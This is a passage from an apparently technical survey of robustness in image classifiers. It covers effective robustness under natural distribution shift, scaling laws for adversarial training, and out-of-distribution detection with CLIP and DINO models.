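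In *Temp-SCONE*, Naiknaware, Singh and colleagues (2025) extend the method to data that change over time by adding a penalty when the network's confidence shifts too much from one period to the next. They tested it on CLEAR, a collection of photographs from ten periods, and on a century of American school portraits. With a transformer on CLEAR, Temp-SCONE was more accurate than SCONE on clean and noisy pictures and had a lower FPR95 in the later periods. With a convolutional network, it was more accurate on noisy pictures, but the detection results were mixed.

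The advantage disappeared when the training data jumped between four unrelated datasets, starting with CIFAR-10. After the first change, both methods had sharply higher FPR95 and lower accuracy. Penalizing sudden shifts in confidence relies on the data changing gradually.

These tests are also easier than ImageNet-C in one important respect. Naiknaware and colleagues trained CLEAR on wild data that included pictures with Gaussian noise, then measured its accuracy on pictures with the same kind of noise. The unfamiliar pictures in training and testing also both came from Places365. This is a fair test for a system that can collect pictures where it will be used and retrain when conditions change. It gives little evidence of how CLEAR would handle a corruption or class that was absent from the wild data, and the experiments did not include attacks.

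In AHA, a 2024 method that Naiknaware and colleagues describe, people label a small number of wild pictures. The method selects these from the range of scores where altered pictures of known classes are hardest to tell from pictures of new classes. The network may give a foggy horse and a camel the same score, but a person can usually tell them apart at a glance. AHA has outperformed SCONE.

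## Checking whether larger models and more data improve all three

Larger models and more data have clearly helped with corrupted images, but they have not made ordinary networks resistant to white-box attacks. Their effect on near-OOD detection depends on the network, the detector and the kind of image. Adversarial training, augmentation and outlier exposure each target a particular failure. Developers who start from a large pretrained network often hope to need none of them, because such networks do better than small ones on most vision tests.

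### Separating robustness from accuracy

A classifier that is more accurate on unaltered images is usually more accurate on altered ones too. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori and colleagues compared 204 ImageNet models. Among the 78 with no special training for robustness, clean accuracy almost perfectly predicted accuracy on ImageNet-V2, a set of newly collected photographs. Larger models would therefore score higher on ImageNet-V2 even if size itself added no robustness.

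The effective robustness score described earlier removes this effect. For a model f, it is

ρ(f) = accuracy of f on shifted images − β(clean accuracy of f)

where β is the accuracy expected of an ordinary model. Taori and colleagues estimated it by fitting a straight line to the ordinary models, after converting each accuracy p to its log-odds, log[p/(1 − p)].

Suppose that, for ordinary models, a shift halves the odds of a correct answer. A model with 80% clean accuracy has odds of 4 to 1, so β predicts odds of 2 to 1 on shifted images, or 67%. Here are three invented models:

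| Model | Clean accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Predicted by β | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, ordinary | 75% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Large, ordinary | 90% | 82% | 82% | 0 |
| Trained on more varied data | 80% | 72% | 67% | +5 points |

The large model is 22 points more accurate than the small one on shifted images, and its accuracy drops less between clean and shifted images (8 points against 15). Its clean accuracy predicts both differences. Only the third model does better on shifted images than its clean accuracy predicts, but the large model is still the best choice for someone who just wants correct labels.

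Taori and colleagues used this measure to test whether robustness to artificial changes carries over to natural ones, and found that it mostly did not. Across the models with special training or extra data, the correlation between effective robustness on artificial corruptions and on ImageNet-V2 was 0.24, and for PGD attacks it was −0.05. Robustness to some single corruptions, such as changed brightness, was a better predictor, but training on those corruptions gave little effective robustness on new photographs.

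Training on more data was the only change that improved robustness on several natural shifts, and it did not always help. On new photographs, a network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes gained 2.1 points of effective robustness and several trained on a billion Instagram pictures gained 1.5, but one trained on 300 million of Google's images lost 0.2. Gains reached 29 points on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings and other renditions.

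The variety of the data may matter more than the amount. When the researchers cut the number of training images per ImageNet class by factors of up to 32, accuracy fell but effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 stayed the same. They warn that this experiment covers only datasets smaller than ImageNet, so it can't rule out that size helps at web scale.

The gap between artificial and natural changes also appears when researchers predict a model's accuracy on new, unlabelled pictures. One method sets a confidence threshold using labelled pictures, then takes the share of new pictures above it as the predicted accuracy. In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten such methods on 29 shifted datasets. Most worked well on artificial corruptions but generally failed on natural shifts. A developer who has checked a method only on ImageNet-C therefore has little reason to trust its estimate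 for pictures from a new hospital or camera.

### Accuracy on corrupted images

DINOv3 has the best ImageNet-C result among fixed models, and it is far better than its clean accuracy would predict. AlexNet labels about 56% of clean images and 21% of corrupted ones correctly, while ResNet-50 labels 76% and 39% correctly. In both cases, corruption divides the odds of a correct answer by about five. The same division would take DINOv3 from 88% on clean images to about 60% on corrupted ones, but it actually scores at least 80%. This prediction is based on only two old networks, and some later ordinary designs also do better than it would suggest, though not by 20 points.

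CLIP shows a similar advantage, even in zero-shot use, where it matches pictures to class names without training on labelled examples. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested a medium-sized CLIP model on clean ImageNet pictures, and then on a mixture of those with ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-V2:

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.2% | 48.8% |
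| ResNet-50 | 76.2% | 54.4% |
| CLIP, zero-shot | 67.0% | 59.2% |
| CLIP with a linear classifier trained on ImageNet | 74.6% | 61.9% |

Relative to a line through the two ResNets, again in log-odds, zero-shot CLIP has an effective robustness of about 12 points, and the version with a trained classifier has about 9. Training the classifier on ImageNet raised clean accuracy by almost 8 points but accuracy on the mixture by less than 3, perhaps because the new layer learned patterns specific to ImageNet photographs. CLIP also differs from the ResNets in size and design, so its effective robustness may not come entirely from its web data.

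Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tried to separate the effects of size and data. They tested 36 models, including CLIP, DINOv2 and PaliGemma, a vision-language model with about 3 billion weights. The test images had random colour changes, overlaid geometric masks, added objects, the ImageNet-C corruptions or the styles of ImageNet-R. For each model they measured the share of correctly labelled images that it mislabelled after the change, averaged over these categories. Their fit is

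failure rate = 137.67 − 12.53 × log₁₀(number of weights) − 0.46 × log₁₀(number of training images)

Making a model ten times larger lowers its failure rate by about 12.5 percentage points, while using ten times more data lowers it by only half a point. The drop is 3.2 points when data is considered alone, because large models usually also have large training sets.

Careful data selection may explain why quantity matters so little. The largest DINOv2 model had the lowest failure rate, 10.3%, after training on 142 million selected images. SigLIP models, trained on about 155 times as many images, nearly matched it. Most CLIP models did worse than expected for the amount of data they were trained on, which Zimmerli and colleagues attribute to noisy image-text pairs from the web.

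This failure rate does not fully control for clean accuracy. In the invented example above, the small ordinary model loses about 20% of its correct answers after the shift and the large one loses about 9%, although neither has any effective robustness. Some of the benefit of size in the 36 models probably also comes from higher clean accuracy.

Training on web-scale data also makes ImageNet-C a weaker test of unfamiliar corruptions. Blurred, grainy and heavily compressed photographs are common online, so a training set of billions of web pictures probably includes many of them. This helps users, but a high score may then come from training on similar corruptions and be a poor predictor of how the model would handle new ones.

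### Attacks on networks without adversarial training

Despite their paper's title, Zimmerli and colleagues used no gradient-based attacks, and they list this as a limitation. The PRBench results showed that such attacks can reduce an accurate ordinary network's robust accuracy to zero.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, looked for the cause of this weakness in CLIP. Starting from random noise, they changed an image until the network matched it strongly to a chosen class or phrase. They repeated this many times and measured how many directions the resulting images varied in, using the participation ratio:

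d = (λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²)

Each λ is the variance of the images along one of D independent directions. If three directions have equal variance and the rest have none, d is 3. For real photographs of one kind of scene, d was about 20. For the images that CLIP matched to a phrase, it was more than 135,000, out of a possible 150,528. A meaningless string of letters gave about the same result as a real phrase. An ordinary ResNet-50 also gave a similar figure, so CLIP's much larger training set had not removed the problem.

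Salvatore and colleagues required a similarity of 0.6 between image and text, while a real photograph of a cat typically scores about 0.3 with "an image of a cat", so these were not borderline matches.

If the images a network classifies as "cat" extend in nearly every direction, almost any picture will have one of them close by, and an attacker needs only a small change to reach it. Consistent with this, across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had a lower d. But the two measures are not independent. The search starts from noise, which already varies in every direction, so a network that still classifies slightly changed noise as "cat" will have a high d almost automatically. The result therefore describes the vulnerability well but is weaker evidence of its cause.

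Defending CLIP still seems to require training on attacks. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) trained a CLIP model on attacked web images and their captions. The model's average accuracy over 14 datasets was 56.1% on clean images and 33.6% under AutoAttack with a budget of 1/255. Even at this budget, a quarter of the one RobustBench uses for ImageNet, the attack removed about 40% of the correct answers.

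A larger pretrained network isn't necessarily easier to defend either. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) describes a system built on DINOv2 that looks for defects in manufactured goods. Under PGD attacks, its AUROC was 6 to 13 points lower with the two larger versions of DINOv2 than with the smallest. The task differs from classification, and the researchers kept most settings the same for all three sizes, which may have favoured the smallest.

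### What scale buys in adversarial training

Size helps much more clearly once adversarial training is in use. The four robust ImageNet models that Reznik and colleagues compared with human judgments differ in size as well as design:

| Model | Weights | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 45 million | 71.0% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 87 million | 74.7% | 49.7% |
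| ConvNeXt-L | 198 million | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | 197 million | 79.7% | 62.3% |

Under attack, the smallest model still correctly classifies 59% of the images it gets right without an attack, compared with 78% for Swin-L, so accuracy under attack improves more than the rise in clean accuracy alone would explain. ResNet-101 also had a shorter training schedule, which accounts for an unknown part of the difference.

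Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured the effect of scale more carefully on CIFAR-10. They adversarially trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 to 316 million weights, on up to 100 million synthetic pictures from image generators of varying quality. The loss followed this pattern:

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

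N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and E is a floor that remains however large N and D become. A, α and β are constants fitted to the results. B and E depend on how closely the synthetic images resemble real ones, so less realistic images reduce the benefit of adding more and raise the floor. If α were 0.3, a network ten times larger would halve the first term and leave the other two unchanged.

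According to the formula for dividing a fixed amount of compute, N and D should grow at roughly the same rate when the synthetic images are good, so with a hundred times more compute, each should be about ten times larger. The previous record holder was too large and was trained on too few images. A network less than a third of its size, trained with the same compute, was about one percentage point more robust. A larger run then raised the record by about three points, to 73.7% under AutoAttack.

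Further gains soon require far more compute. The formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with unlimited compute and perfect synthetic images. Getting close to that limit would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, at least a hundred million times as many as the record run. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that scaling alone is impractical and that progress needs better training algorithms and network designs. The leading CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's 2026 comparison has the same basic design as their record network, and its robust accuracy is only 1.6 points higher.

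Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that the limit comes partly from the test, because an attack can change a picture so much that its label is no longer right. Three members of the team looked at the 2,629 attacked pictures that their best network got wrong. If people would label the rest of the attacked test set correctly, average human accuracy on the whole set would be 90.5%, close to the predicted limit. The team judged 727 of these 2,629 pictures invalid because they no longer showed a clear object or clearly showed the wrong one. Without them, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.5%.

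This is good evidence that the standard CIFAR-10 test has a ceiling below 100%. The close match between the two 90% figures is less convincing because one comes from three people and the other from extending a curve far beyond the data.

GPT-4, a multimodal chat model, labelled 44% of the same 2,629 pictures correctly, compared with about 64% for the average person in the study. This is a black-box test because the attack was made for another network. An attack tailored to GPT-4 would probably lower its accuracy further. GPT-4 is also well behind current chat models.

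Newer multimodal models can spend more computation on each answer. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that this can greatly improve resistance to strong attacks, but only if training has prepared the model to use the extra computation to resist them. Extra computation that improved results on clean data did not necessarily improve results under attack.

### Do better classifiers detect unfamiliar classes better?

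Researchers disagree about whether more accurate classifiers are also better at detecting out-of-distribution inputs. Vaze and colleagues (2022) and Galil and colleagues (2023) found that they are. In OpenOOD v1.5, however, Zhang and colleagues found that some transformers with higher clean accuracy were worse at detection.

Much of the disagreement arises because the groups compared different models. Li and colleagues found that, across 54 models, AUROC rose with clean accuracy until accuracy reached about 75%, then varied widely among the more accurate models. A comparison of only strong models may therefore show no trend, even though a clear one appears when many weak models are included. Krumpl and colleagues found that, among ResNet-50s alone, AUROC fell as accuracy rose above the baseline's.

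Pictures that a network mislabels contribute to this pattern because they get lower familiarity scores. Krumpl and colleagues found a 23-point gap in AUROC between correctly labelled and mislabelled pictures when using plain confidence. If that gap held everywhere, raising accuracy from 45% to 75% would add about 7 points to AUROC even if the network got no better at recognising new classes. Going from 76% to 81% would add only about 1 point, which other differences between networks can easily hide.

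The choice of detector can reverse the conclusion about whether a transformer improves out-of-distribution detection. In Yahiaoui and colleagues' tests, moving from a ResNet-50 to a transformer greatly improved Mahalanobis on ImageNet's far out-of-distribution sets but left ASH close to chance.

Li and colleagues argue against relying on accuracy, because training rewards a classifier only for telling the known classes apart. They trained a network on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 54%, because training had not required the network to learn how cats differ from dogs.

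Networks trained on all of ImageNet contained more of the necessary information, but the detector could not isolate it. Keeping only the most useful directions in the activations improved Mahalanobis detection by more than 10 points on average. However, the researchers needed the unfamiliar pictures to find those directions, and the best directions for one set made detection worse on others.

### Near-OOD detection with pretrained networks

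Large pretrained networks may reduce this problem, because their training covers far more than one list of classes. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, used frozen DINO networks and fitted detectors to familiar pictures without their labels. One detector was a version of Mahalanobis with a single average for all classes. The other, ReSCOPED, trains a small diffusion model on the activations z and computes

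T(z) = ‖s(z)‖² / κ(z)

Here s(z) is a vector that points in the direction in which the activations become more typical of the training data. Its length shows how steeply they do so, and κ(z) measures how the vector changes around z. For a standard Gaussian in d dimensions, T is the squared distance from the centre divided by d, and nearly all samples have a T close to 1. A point twice as far out as usual has a T of 4, and a point at the centre has a T of 0. Both are unusual, even though the probability density is highest at the centre. ReSCOPED flags images whose T is rare among familiar images.

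The two detectors sometimes differed noticeably on weaker networks, and neither was always better. Both improved with larger and newer DINO networks, and the gap between them almost disappeared. With a large DINOv3 network, ReSCOPED reached an AUROC of 94.3% at distinguishing CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10. The OpenOOD detectors in the earlier table, which used a ResNet-18, reached at most 81% on CIFAR-100's near sets. These results are only roughly comparable because the near sets also include Tiny ImageNet, but a 13-point difference is large for near-OOD detection.

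CLIP has been less impressive. The table gives near-OOD AUROC for a simple confidence score, in per cent. The CLIP figures are for zero-shot use and come from Humblot-Renaux and colleagues:

| Network | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet trained on the familiar classes | 80.3 | 76.0 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 68.8 | 68.1 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 73.6 | 68.9 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 80.1 | 73.3 |

The largest of these CLIP models has about three times as many weights as the other two and is better at detection, but it only matches a small ResNet on CIFAR-100 and does worse on ImageNet, except on the far sets, where it scores 91% against 85%. One likely reason for the difference from DINO is that zero-shot CLIP is given only the names of the familiar classes, while Barkley and colleagues' detectors learned from thousands of familiar pictures.

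Combining networks gave better out-of-distribution detection than using any one alone. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues averaged the class probabilities of a ResNet-18, zero-shot CLIP and CLIP with a trained linear classifier. On NINCO, the average had an AUROC of 82%, compared with 75% to 78% for each network alone.

### What "unfamiliar" means for a model trained on the web

CLIP has probably seen many of the classes that a test counts as unknown. The reverse also happens. A class can be on the classifier's list but rare on the web, which Humblot-Renaux and colleagues call zero-shot shift. They tested it with satellite images and close-ups of textures, comparing zero-shot CLIP with a ResNet-18 fine-tuned on the familiar classes:

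| Familiar pictures | Accuracy, ResNet-18 | Accuracy, CLIP | Near-OOD AUROC, ResNet-18 | Near-OOD AUROC, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 69.2% | 67.0% | 77.7% | 75.1% |
| Satellite images | 99.8% | 70.1% | 94.9% | 72.5% |
| Textures | 79.5% | 55.8% | 71.5% | 59.6% |

CLIP is close to the ResNet on ImageNet but far behind it on the other two datasets. Most tests of CLIP-based detectors use everyday photographs of objects, so they overstate how well these detectors work on satellite images.

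With a vision-language model, unlike an ordinary classifier, the developer can add names of unfamiliar classes to the list of labels. If a picture matches an added name such as "camel" better than any known class, the system can decline to answer. This works very well when the developer knows which unfamiliar classes to expect, but developers usually don't. NegLabel, a method that fills the list with words unlike the known classes, raised the medium-sized CLIP model's near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet from 68.9% to 73.2%. However, it lowered the model's near-OOD AUROC from 71.9% to 65.9% on satellite images and from 61.8% to 55.0% on textures.

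A developer who wants to detect inputs that are new to the network itself needs to know what was in its pretraining data. But Zimmerli and colleagues found that developers do not document this data in any standard way.
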